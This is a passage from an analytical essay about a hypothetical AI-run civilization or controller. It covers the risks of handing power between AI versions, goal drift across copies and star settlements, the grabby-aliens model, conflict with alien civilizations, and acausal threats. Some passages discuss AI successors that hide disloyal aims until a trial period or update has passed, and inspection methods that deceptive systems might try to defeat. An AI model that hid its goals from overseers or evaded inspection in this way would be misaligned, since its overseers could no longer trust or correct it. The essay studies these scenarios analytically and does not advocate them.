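That doubt could lead to conflict. An old version that suspects the new one of having different aims has reason to act before the handover, like a general about to lose his army to machines. The old version could keep a veto for a trial period, but a disloyal successor would behave well until the trial ended, and a permanent veto would create two centres of power.

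A handover can also be easy. During the incident at OpenAI, the agent that had started the main message board met a newcomer with the same task and far more remaining resources. The older agent wrote up its findings, and the newcomer took over much of the organising. But the older agent's run was nearly over, so it gave up little, whereas a controller that expected to rule for another thousand years would give up much more.

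### Why an AI controller could be unusually united

Members of a human government can form factions because they have separate careers, families and private thoughts, and an AI controller might have none of these. Hammond and colleagues think two people rarely share exactly the same objectives, but that it is much easier to give AI agents the same goal. They also expect coordination failures between such agents to become less common as AI gets better at communicating and at reasoning about others.

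Inspection could strengthen this unity. Independent powers have trouble verifying that a rival runs the program it hands over, but a controller that owns all the computers can check directly. If it could also read a system's goals from its internal workings, it could find a disloyal subordinate before any plot began. A king can't inspect a general this way. But the inspection methods would have to work even on systems trying to defeat them, and the controller would need to trust whatever carried out the inspection.

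AI systems that already disagreed might also be able to merge. Suppose one wants to spend all available resources on medicine, another wants to spend them all on exploring space, and their relative strength entitles the first to 60% and the second to 40%. They could shut themselves down and leave a single successor with a combined goal. How the successor divided the resources would depend on the formula for that goal. If *a* and *b* are the shares spent on medicine and exploration, a successor that maximised 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* would spend everything on medicine, because each unit spent there adds more to the total. One that maximised *a*⁰·⁶*b*⁰·⁴ would split the resources 60–40. Each side would have to confirm that the other had kept no hidden copy, but after that no separate party would remain to break the deal. Human coalition partners can't merge this way, so any of them could later decide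 to break their agreement.

The drawback of shared design is that a flaw in one copy is likely to be in all of them. Suppose a controller relies on 1,000 systems, each with a 1% chance of turning disloyal. If they fail independently, about ten will be disloyal, and the other 990 can probably contain them. If they can only fail together, there is a 99% chance that none will be disloyal and a 1% chance that the controller will lose control of everything. If that happened, conflict might still be brief, since nobody left could resist much. The resulting future could be terrible, but most of the loss would come from the new controller's aims rather than from fighting.

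A long war is more likely when a change reaches only some of the systems. If a faulty update alters the goals of half the copies, the two halves will have similar abilities and know each other's methods, and each will have reason to think the other is corrupted. Updating every copy at once would avoid this split but would leave no unaltered copies to resist a bad update. Updating a small group first and keeping it away from weapons and other critical systems would probably be safer, provided the new version didn't hide its aims until the rest had received it.

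## Settlements too far away to govern

A controller that expands beyond the Solar System will have to rule places it can't reach quickly. No signal travels faster than light, so sending an order to the nearest star and getting a reply takes more than eight years. Across the Milky Way, the same exchange takes about 200,000 years. A settlement that faces a plot, a plague or a failing power supply has to deal with it before instructions could arrive.

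### How a province becomes a rival

Suppose a settlement 20 light-years away revolts. News reaches the capital 20 years later. If the capital's warships travel at a quarter of the speed of light, they arrive 80 years after that, so the rebels have a century to prepare. If the rebels' industry doubles every ten years, it will have grown about a thousandfold by the time the fleet arrives. A shortage of raw materials might stop this growth much earlier. But the fleet's commander would be as far from the capital as the rebels, and might join them instead of fighting.

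A settlement can also become independent without a revolt. Its governor needs the authority to make decisions because the capital learns local facts only decades later. The capital's orders are based on that outdated information, so even a loyal governor will sometimes have good reason to ignore them. After a few generations, the capital can't tell sensible disobedience from disloyalty, and the governors have learned that neither is punished. By then the settlement is independent in practice, though not formally.

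How far away a settlement must be before it becomes ungovernable is open to dispute. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković calls delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System trivial. He compares delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia or more would cause the kind of trouble that pessimists expect.

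The comparison understates the controller's problem, since a Roman governor usually waited only weeks or months for an answer. Long lives would make the delay matter less. The eight years it takes to get a reply from the nearest star are as small a part of a 10,000-year life as three weeks are of an 80-year one. Fast minds would have the opposite effect. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would do the equivalent of 8,000 years of thinking during that wait. Even an exchange with Mars, which can take about 40 minutes, would be equivalent to a four-week wait.

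### The race for empty stars

Once settlements make their own decisions, those that expand fastest may end up with most of the territory. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) derives the consequences of this competition, assuming that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that each star goes to whoever lands first because nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed stars.

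For example, suppose good stars are 10 light-years apart and ships take 20 years to cross the gap. Settlers who spend 100 years building up each colony before sending out new ships advance 10 light-years every 120 years. Settlers who spend only 50 years building advance the same distance every 70 years. The faster group gets 1,000 light-years from home after 7,000 years, and the slower group arrives 5,000 years later to find the best stars taken.

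This pressure continues until nobody at the frontier can go any faster. In Hanson's model, on average only one of the ships that a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony. If two survived, the colonists could have launched fewer ships a little sooner and pulled ahead of everyone else. They end up valuing whatever keeps them at the front, and they spend their resources on reaching the next star. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The resources spent on the race are lost to rivalry even if nobody fights, though slower settlers could later use what remains.

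Competition has already produced a way of life that few people would have chosen. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers because farming could feed more people on the same land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease.

A controller in power before the first launch could prevent a race to settle the stars by dividing them up in advance. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The controller would have to act early, because nothing it sent later could catch a ship already travelling near the maximum speed.

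The race also depends on there being many generations of settlers, since selection works by repeatedly favouring the fastest. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, and that long-range settlement would involve few generations, so evolutionary pressure would be weaker. According to a summary in *Relativistic Colonization*, the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would copy itself and send the copies to the stars around it.

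Crossing 100,000 light-years in 10-light-year hops takes 10,000 generations of settlements. If a settlement's goals have a 0.1% chance of changing each time it founds another, the chance that they stay the same throughout is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. With only two generations, the chance is 99.8%. Direct launches would also put the controller's own machines at most stars before any rebel could get there.

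### Why Deudney and Torres expect war

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would endanger civilization and perhaps the human species. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* lists war between planets among Deudney's particular concerns. Deudney expects settlers to compete for new territory, as rival colonists did on Earth, and fears that whoever could steer asteroids would use them as weapons. *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* says that Earth's deep gravity well would make it an easy target, and that danger from outside could help a totalitarian government take over the whole planet.

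None of this depends on long delays, so the argument applies less strongly to a controller that already governs Earth when settlement begins. Its orders would reach Neptune in about four hours, and it could communicate with every planet faster than most governments could with their provinces before the telegraph.

Phil Torres's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) considers settlements among the stars, where communication is much slower. It argues that peace among settled worlds would require some authority over all of them, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called a Leviathan, and that nobody could build one that worked at that scale. It concludes that settling space would leave humanity unable to rule out a catastrophic war.

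Torres argues in Nautilus that no central authority could govern distant space settlements. The planet Gliese 581 d, one of Torres's examples, is 20.4 light-years away, so police sent from Earth would arrive generations after the crime. Settlers in different environments would evolve apart and redesign their own bodies and minds, until they were separate species with separate cultures. They would find it hard to read one another's intentions, and some might doubt that the others were conscious at all. Each would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would mistake its defences for preparations to attack.

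Torres thinks deterrence would not protect these species. With billions of them, a victim might not know which one to punish. New weapons have also often appeared before any defence against them, and even a brief period of vulnerability could be fatal to a species. So even a peaceful species might strike first, for the same reason that a declining state attacks a rising one.

Torres also doubts that democracy or trade would keep the peace, because settlements might not be democratic or trade with one another. Deudney thinks settlements would be governed like ships, which he says are never democracies. *Dark Skies* (2023), a review of Deudney's book of the same name, offers eighteenth-century pirate ships as a counterexample.

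As *Thomas Hobbes in Space* observes, the argument shows at most that nobody could rule out such a war, not that one is likely. The argument also assumes that the settlements start out free to diverge, which a single controller might not allow.

### What a controller could require before departure

All settlers are within a few hours' reach of the controller's police before they leave. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a system for governing the galaxy may have to be in place before the first interstellar ship leaves. One of the simplest systems would be to send only settlers or machines whose goals the controller had checked. In a follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone suggests sending the same AI systems to every star, so that they all act roughly alike, and updating them from a central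 source.

This requires reliable checks at launch and no drift afterwards. Even if redundant copies protected the stored goals from decay, the settlement could change its mind. Ćirković thinks ideologies would spread between stars by radio more easily than by conquest, and a persuasive message could turn a settlement that had been loyal at launch. The settlement could protect itself by ignoring all messages, but then it would miss updates from home. If it listened only to the capital, whoever captured the capital's transmitter could subvert every settlement at once.

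The checks would have to be extraordinarily good. Stone quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that 100 billion settled star systems go through 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century. If settlements fail independently, each can have only about a one in ten trillion chance of becoming disloyal per century to keep the chance of any doing so to about 1%. But the controller needs this standard only if one disloyal settlement can ruin the others. If the damage stays local, each failure affects only a hundred-billionth of the settled stars, and the controller could tolerate a great many failures.

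Another option is to let settlers keep their own goals but bind them by agreement. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that other powerholders could refuse to let a potentially destructive one leave the Solar System without verifiable commitments. An ordinary promise would be worth little, since no court could enforce it once the settlers had left. Assadi discusses a proposal that countries signing a treaty deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it, but losing a deposit left at home would barely deter settlers who never expected to return. "Treaty bots", machines that both sides build to enforce an agreement, could travel with the settlers.

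A contest in 2015 showed how hard it would be to trust a jointly built machine. Competitors had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked correct to expert readers but secretly gave false results. The winning program could certify an object as a warhead when it contained very little nuclear material, which would let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi adds that if future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, they may not understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. A settler's AI might then be unable to prove that it would keep a promise, even if it meant to.

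The controller could instead send guards with the settlers. This would remove the delay, but the controller would then depend on the guards, who would have to stay loyal as far from home and for as long as the settlers. Machines that only watched and raised the alarm would be less dangerous to the controller than an armed garrison, but somebody nearby would still have to respond. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* also considers a central enforcer that limits how many stars anyone may own and keeps enough resources to defeat anyone who takes more. Stone recognises that such an enforcer would have to spread its forces out to respond quickly but keep them together to win. It could also become corrupt, and settlements could evade the limit by combining their resources.

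Finally, the controller could limit expansion. If nobody left the Solar System, distance would create no rivals, but the controller would give up almost all the resources within reach. Alternatively, it could send machines to gather energy or build things it valued, while everyone with independent power stayed at home. It would then give up much less, but the machines would still have to pass the same checks. Under either policy, the controller would have to stop every unauthorised launch, since one escape could start Hanson's race.

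Ćirković objects to such restrictions on moral grounds. He argues that if diversity between stars is dangerous enough to justify suppressing it, the same reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, a conclusion he finds repugnant. For anyone who shares his view, perfect checks on settlers could be worse than the conflict they prevented.

### Drifting apart without fighting

If the checks fail, the settlements may still leave one another alone. Hobbes's war requires people who want the same scarce things and can reach each other. Ćirković argues that interstellar attackers would have little to gain. Even if settlers held 99% of the galaxy's stars, a billion or more would remain undefended, and an expedition could take one of those instead. Defenders would know the area better and could concentrate their forces more easily. If they were about to lose, they could destroy anything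 worth stealing.

Defenders also have some physical advantages. Stone suggests surrounding star systems with debris to destroy fast-moving attackers. Hitting a one-gram pebble at 90% of the speed of light releases energy equivalent to about 28,000 tons of TNT, nearly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. An invading ship would have to slow down, which takes fuel and gives the defenders more time.

Assadi argues that a group with a strong enough defensive advantage could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life before ocean-going ships reached them, because farmers couldn't get there. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can pass between them. The controller would have lost those regions, and their inhabitants might fill them with things it considered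 worthless or terrible. That loss would come from the inhabitants' different aims and would not count as conflict.

But attackers who only want to destroy have a much easier task than invaders, because they don't have to slow down and a planet can't dodge. If they launched a projectile at 90% of the speed of light from 20 light-years away, the target would see the launch just over two years before being hit. Ćirković's point about undefended stars doesn't help against someone who attacks out of fear or hatred. Stone argued in 2025 that destructive power would eventually overcome any defence, but in 2026 leaned towards the view that defenders have the advantage.

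### Threats that need no invasion

Good defences also protect extorters. Suppose a settlement wants the controller to run billions of copies of the settlers' minds on the controller's computers. The settlement threatens to create billions of suffering minds within its own territory unless the controller agrees. The controller can't easily punish the settlers if their star is hard to attack. Like Alice's threat to mistreat animals, this one works only because its target cares about the victims.

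Distance also causes problems for the extorter. At 20 light-years, it waits 40 years for an answer, and it has to convince the controller that the suffering minds are real. If it could fake the evidence, it could make the threat without harming anyone, and a controller who knew this might ignore the threat. Reliable inspection from afar would remove that doubt.

Vacuum decay would be a far more powerful threat. Forethought thinks it unlikely that anyone could destroy much of the universe alone, but mentions that someone might threaten to trigger vacuum decay to extort concessions. Its "wild guess" is that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million powerholders would cause destruction on this scale. Even at the lower rate, 100 billion independent settlements would include about a thousand such powerholders. The estimate assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do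 today, so settlements founded by near-identical machines should contain fewer of them.

Nobody knows whether a weapon that triggers vacuum decay is possible. In 2025 Stone guessed that there was a 50% chance that physics allows vacuum decay, whereas Ćirković calls the idea that our vacuum might be unstable pure speculation. If someone could trigger it, defences around individual stars would be useless, and the controller would depend on the checks it had made before the settlers left and on any monitors it had sent with them.

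## Meeting alien civilizations

A controller can inspect its own settlers before they leave, but it can't do the same with a civilization that began on another planet. Even a singleton that had united the whole Milky Way would become one power among several if it met an independent civilization of comparable strength. How much it could lose depends first on whether there are other civilizations to meet.

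### The grabby aliens model

From far away, Hanson's race for empty stars would look like a bubble growing in every direction. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how common such bubbles are. It calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents civilizations like ours from arising there, and loses territory only to another grabby civilization. The model's three parameters are how steeply the chance of producing such a civilization rises with time, how soon such civilizations begin to appear, and how fast they expand.

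The first parameter comes from the history of life. The model assumes that evolution must complete *n* "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2⁶, or 64. Medical researchers use the same mathematics for cancer, where a single cell typically has to acquire six or seven rare mutations.

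On planets where evolution completes all the hard steps in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however difficult each one is. If Earth's habitable period lasts 5.4 billion years and there are *n* hard steps, the average gap is 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, but complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

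For the second parameter, they treat humanity's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. This works even if humanity never becomes grabby. In their analogy, someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could probably jump, without jumping.

The third parameter, expansion speed, can be estimated from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. In the model, they hold a third to a half of the universe at a typical starting date, and most of those visible from Earth would look far larger than the full Moon. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see some. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from a civilization that started a billion light-years away and spread at 30% of the speed of light would reach us 2.3 billion years before its settlers did. At 90% of the speed of light, the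 gap would be only about 110 million years. Fast civilizations are therefore visible only briefly before they arrive, and after that no civilization like ours remains to observe them. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

Hanson and colleagues think such civilizations exist because humanity seems to have appeared very early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times as long. If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing it. Most civilizations should then arise in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than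 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would explain our early date, because if they will soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises in empty space has to do so before then.

On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and arise about once per million galaxies. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Faster expansion and more hard steps mean an earlier meeting. The middle half of the estimates runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years from now with six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, and from 0.2 to 0.9 billion years with twelve steps and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light.

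### Doubts about the model

These figures depend on the model's assumption that grabby civilizations exist. Our early appearance may have a simpler explanation. For example, planets around small stars may be barren because flares strip their atmospheres or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if advanced life has to develop much as it did on Earth. Many planets, for instance, seem to be covered by oceans, where most of these problems would hardly matter.

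Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the hard-steps assumption, and builds a model without it. In this model, once the universe is old enough, every galaxy has the same constant chance of launching a self-spreading technology, such as probes that copy themselves. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first could have set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. So either aggressive expansion is extremely rare, or much of the universe is already full and we happen to live in one of the gaps.

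Expanding civilizations might also be hard to see. *Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding, 2024) describes "quiet expansionist aliens" that spread widely without making obvious changes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of conspicuous civilizations doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines. Hanson and colleagues accept that if we have overlooked alien territory, the empty sky no longer shows that expansion is fast. A neighbour could then be much closer than the model suggests. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, puts any civilizations spanning many galaxies on the order of a billion light-years away.

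### The chance that we are alone

There may be no alien civilizations to meet. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that an empty universe should not surprise us. Scientists often estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying factors such as the share of planets with life and the share of those that develop intelligence. Using a single best guess for each factor hides how uncertain the result is.

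A toy example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilization. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for each, one star in a billion has a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because several low values can easily occur together.

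Most of the uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' calculation is about how often life begins. Their median estimate is one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, but they allow for the rate to be wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude. Before taking into account that we have seen no sign of aliens, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

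The lack of any sign of aliens raises the second figure to between 39% and 85%. The low end is based only on a search of 1,000 stars that found nothing. The high end assumes that civilizations tend to settle their galaxies permanently, which makes their absence here strong evidence that few ever arose. Expecting grabby behaviour therefore supports an estimate closer to the high end, unless other evidence, such as our early date, lowers it. Some civilizations in the observable universe would also be too far away ever to meet, so the chance that none are within reach is higher than the chance that we are alone.

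### What our own existence shows

Much of the disagreement is about what we can conclude from the fact that we exist here and now. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), I should reason as if I were a random member of some group of observers that actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), my existence is also evidence that there are many observers. If two theories fit the astronomical data equally well, but one implies 100 times as many civilizations like ours, SIA moves the odds from even to 100 to 1 in favor of the theory with more civilizations.

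The argument from our early date uses SSA, and its result depends on which group we compare ourselves with. Hanson and colleagues use civilizations that are not yet grabby, and a deadline makes our date ordinary among those. If we also count the inhabitants of grabby civilizations, who could vastly outnumber everyone else, it becomes strange that we are not among them. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* argues similarly that we should almost certainly belong to a civilization that spans our galaxy, and that since we don't, either such civilizations hardly ever arise or something is wrong with the reasoning.

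On a rough calculation, SIA instead makes neighbours very likely. In Kipping's model, the number of observers like us is proportional to λe^(−*k*λ), where λ is the rate at which galaxies launch expansions and *k* depends on the speed and the time available. A higher λ goes with more civilizations but leaves less room for them. The number is greatest at λ = 1/*k*, when expansion has already filled 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the universe. The calculation assumes that civilizations like ours are common wherever expansions are common.

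SIA is controversial. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for it flawed or inconclusive. SIA also leads to the "presumptuous philosopher" problem, in which a philosopher declares that the theory with a trillion times as many observers is almost certainly true and tells physicists not to bother testing it. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) calls this result apparently absurd and proposes a rule that uses all of a person's evidence, including specific memories, without treating that person as a random sample of any group.

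So the chance of ever meeting another civilization could be small or close to 100%, depending on which rule is right. The chance is too large to ignore if contact would do great harm.

### A border between old civilizations

Contact on the scale of the grabby model would happen along a border between two civilizations that had each been expanding for perhaps hundreds of millions of years. At the average density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, a civilization spanning a million galaxies would fill a sphere about 490 million light-years in radius. Sending a question from the border to the centre and getting an answer would take about a billion years, and the expansion of the universe would make it take longer.

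The two civilizations might have similar technology, even if one was much older. If the laws of physics limit what any technology can do, both probably reached those limits long before they met. Each could then estimate what the other could build from a given amount of matter, which would remove some of the private information that Fearon identifies as a cause of war. They would still know little about each other's aims, reserves and earlier commitments. Lane adds in *Self-Preservation and Information* that no civilization could be sure its physics was final, so none could be sure it had the stronger weapons.

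Lane gives several reasons to expect hostility. A civilization with almost any goal has reason to protect itself, and other civilizations are the most dangerous threat it faces. The novelist Liu Cixin compares the universe to a dark forest in which every hunter moves silently and shoots anyone he finds, since he can't tell who will become dangerous. A civilization 100 light-years away that detects our radio signals sees us as we were a century ago, and we could have advanced a great deal before it responded. Even a weak neighbour could endanger a civilization by revealing its location to someone stronger. Lane thinks even one civilization acting on this logic would put everyone else in its galaxy at risk.

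The dark forest argument is strongest for small civilizations. A single strike might destroy a species that lives on one planet, and such a species can hope to hide. A civilization spread over a million galaxies would be hard to conceal and almost impossible to destroy at once, and its survivors could retaliate. Two such civilizations would have much less reason to attack first.

Lane also argues that tit-for-tat, the usual route to cooperation, could fail. Each side cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move, so if one side mistakes a harmless act for an attack, the two take turns retaliating until another mistake happens to break the pattern. Civilizations with no shared language or history would make such mistakes often. They could reduce the damage by sometimes not retaliating, though a neighbour might learn to exploit this. At a border where each side can talk to the other's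 outposts within years, they could also find out what an act meant before responding.

According to Lane, a civilization that expected to live long enough might worry about a risk a million years away as much as we worry about one a century away. But it would also put more value on a peace that lasts for billions of years, and neighbours who will always share a border have plenty of time to reward good behaviour.

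Civilizations that met would also have things to exchange. Lane argues that carrying matter between stars takes too many resources to be worthwhile, whereas information is easy to send and hard to get elsewhere. A neighbour with its own science and history would therefore be more useful if it survived. Grabby civilizations would still compete for territory, since they use resources where they find them. But they might care about quite different things, in which case each could concede things that it valued little and the other valued highly. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that met would fight or keep peaceful borders.

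One reason for pessimism is that after a race to settle space like the one Hanson describes, the negotiators at the frontier could be the least accommodating members of both civilizations. A controller could prevent this on its own side by settling space without a race, but it couldn't choose its neighbour's negotiators.

### How much territory is at stake

Even a bad war might affect only a small part of each civilization, because most of its territory would be far from the border. If a civilization fills a sphere and its neighbours can contest an outer layer a fraction *d* of the radius deep, the share of its volume at stake is 1 − (1 − *d*)³.

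| Depth of the contested layer (share of radius) | Share of volume at stake |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 49% |

If only the outer 1% of the radius is contested, 3% of the volume is at stake, and this rises to 27% if the outer 10% is contested. The share of volume is much larger than the share of radius because a sphere's outer layers contain the most space. For the civilization with a million galaxies, 1% of the radius is about 5 million light-years, twice the distance from the Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy. Invading that deep would take enormous effort, especially if defenders have the advantage around each star.

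Fighting at the border could destroy at most these shares. If the two sides destroyed a tenth of a 3% layer and divided the rest, each would lose 0.3% of its volume to destruction. Any galaxies that changed hands would count as lost to different aims, as they would if a settlement's aims drifted peacefully.

In the simulations by Hanson and colleagues, civilizations that start late are squeezed into the gaps between older ones. A layer of the same thickness takes up a larger share of a small territory. Five million light-years is 1% of the radius for a civilization with a million galaxies, but about 2% for one with 100,000, which puts more than 6% of its volume at stake. Real territories would also be less regular than spheres, which increases the share further because a sphere has the smallest surface for its volume.

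Neighbours could also cause losses before anyone fought, because each side gains territory by arriving first. If two civilizations start at the same time and expand towards each other at half and three quarters of the speed of light, the slower one gets 40% of the distance between them instead of half. With neighbours that fast on every side, it would get only about half the territory it would have if they all expanded at the same speed. A controller that could otherwise settle the stars slowly and carefully would be under the same pressure to hurry as Hanson's colonists.

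### Threats that reach past the border

The geometry limits what an alien civilization can seize, but not what it can threaten to do. Like a distant settlement, it could threaten to create suffering minds deep inside its own territory. It could demand concessions from any part of the controller's territory, including galaxies its fleets could never reach. Its demands could travel at the speed of light and arrive before its settlers.

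If such threats were common, the damage could exceed anything lost at the border. A civilization might be surrounded by a dozen neighbours of its own size, each devoting 0.1% of its resources to such harm. If each unit of harm cancels ten units of good, the damage equals 12 × 0.1% × 10, or 12% of the value the civilization could produce. That is four times what it could lose in a 1% border layer, even if fighting destroyed the whole layer. If each unit of harm cancels a hundred units of good, the damage exceeds everything the civilization could produce.

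These numbers are only illustrations, and the neighbours may never make such threats. They would first have to learn what the controller cared about, and the prospect of refusal or retaliation might deter them. The controller could try to keep its values secret, but that would make good trades harder to find. A civilization that didn't care what happened outside its borders would be safe from this kind of threat, though few people would want to become that indifferent just for protection.

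Vacuum decay would again be the extreme case. Hanson and colleagues credit the physicist Adam Brown with the suggestion that grabby civilizations might even trigger it soon after they begin. A unified civilization could stop its own members from using such a weapon, but it could not stop other civilizations from doing so.

### One negotiator or many

Division can be disastrous when outsiders arrive. When Hernán Cortés marched on the Aztec capital in 1519, the rival state of Tlaxcala joined him and supplied most of the soldiers he needed. An alien civilization that met many human powers could likewise ally with some against others, or threaten whichever would give in most easily. A single controller could refuse to give in to threats and could promise peace on behalf of everyone, whereas a treaty with one of a hundred powers would not bind the rest.

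Unity helps most when one party's mistake harms everyone. Suppose each of 100 powers has a 1% chance of provoking a war that would engulf them all. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63%, compared with 1% for a single controller with the same chance of provoking a war. But if each war destroyed only the power that started it, the expected loss would be 1% of the total in both cases. Most of the 100 powers would then almost certainly survive, while a single controller would still run a 1% risk of losing everything.

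The Inca empire shows the danger of depending on one decision-maker. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured its ruler, Atahualpa, with fewer than 200 men. Atahualpa kept giving orders from captivity, and his subjects collected a huge ransom of gold and silver instead of attacking. Aliens who deceived or subverted a single controller could gain control of its whole territory in the same way. Against many independent powers, they would have to succeed repeatedly, and the later targets would have been warned. Both conquests are imperfect comparisons, because the Spaniards had better weapons and carried diseases that killed vast numbers of people, while mature civilizations might be more evenly matched.

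Many powers could also try different approaches and learn from one another. If one power's treaty failed, other powers close enough to see the result could write a better one. A controller with a single policy might repeat the same mistake at every border. If its rule against bullying clashed with its neighbour's, as in Kokotajlo's example, fighting could break out along the whole border.

A single controller would in effect have many negotiators. If an answer from the centre takes a billion years, delegates at the border have to decide for themselves, united only by the instructions they carry. The controller would have to write those instructions long before it knew anything about the civilization the delegates would meet. Detailed instructions would probably contain errors, while vague ones would let delegates adopt different policies and make separate deals. The controller could give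 each border region a different policy so that one mistake didn't affect them all. But each region would then need the freedom to make and keep its own agreements, and aliens could try to turn the regions against one another.

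## Threats from civilizations that can never be contacted

If the universe is large enough, most civilizations will never be able to exchange messages with the controller. The expansion of the universe keeps moving distant galaxies out of one another's reach, and an infinite universe would contain infinitely many civilizations that could never receive a signal from here.

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that civilizations that can never contact each other could still threaten each other. In an acausal threat, neither party can affect or signal the other, and the threat works only because each predicts what the other will do. The threatener can do harm only in its own part of the universe, so the target has to care about what happens there. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals in her part of the universe, for example, Bob has to care about those animals for the threat to work.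 Many decision theorists would deny that such a threat could give anyone a reason to act. Whether they are right depends on what makes a choice rational, which is unsettled.

### Choices that match without contact

Two pupils in distant towns who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Neither influences the other, but each can be sure what the other has written. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who compared rational choice to this calculation. Pupils work out the answer rather than choose it. Likewise, if reasoning leads one person to a decision, it should lead anyone who reasons the same way to the same decision.

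This matters in a prisoner's dilemma between near-copies, such as copies of an AI might face. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the best-known acausal threat, gives an example in which each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects, so it recommends defecting. Two players who follow it therefore get $1 each, even if they are exact copies of each other.

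Under evidential decision theory, a player also treats its own choice as evidence of what the other player will choose. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *r*, cooperating earns an average of 10*r* dollars and defecting earns *r* + 15(1 − *r*) dollars. Cooperating is better if *r* is above 62.5%. Near-copies that make the same choice 90% of the time can expect $9 from cooperating and $2.40 from defecting.

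Under updateless decision theory, developed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned the details of its own situation. Two updateless agents who know they reason alike cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better under a shared policy of cooperating than under a shared policy of defecting.

The evidential and updateless theories can recommend different choices when a player learns something unwelcome. In a game Oesterheld describes, 20 players can each add either $2 to everyone else's payoff or $5 to their own. They get $38 each if they all cooperate and $5 each if they all defect. Before posting a reply, a player meets a postal worker who predicts these games almost perfectly and says that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice no longer reveals much about the others, so an evidential player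 defects. But every player hears much the same thing, so nearly everyone defects. They would have done better by deciding beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker said, as the updateless theory recommends.

Sticking to a policy can leave you worse off in a particular case. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses you $100, yet an updateless agent still pays. A threatened party has also had bad news, and faces a similar choice between making the best of it and keeping to a policy.

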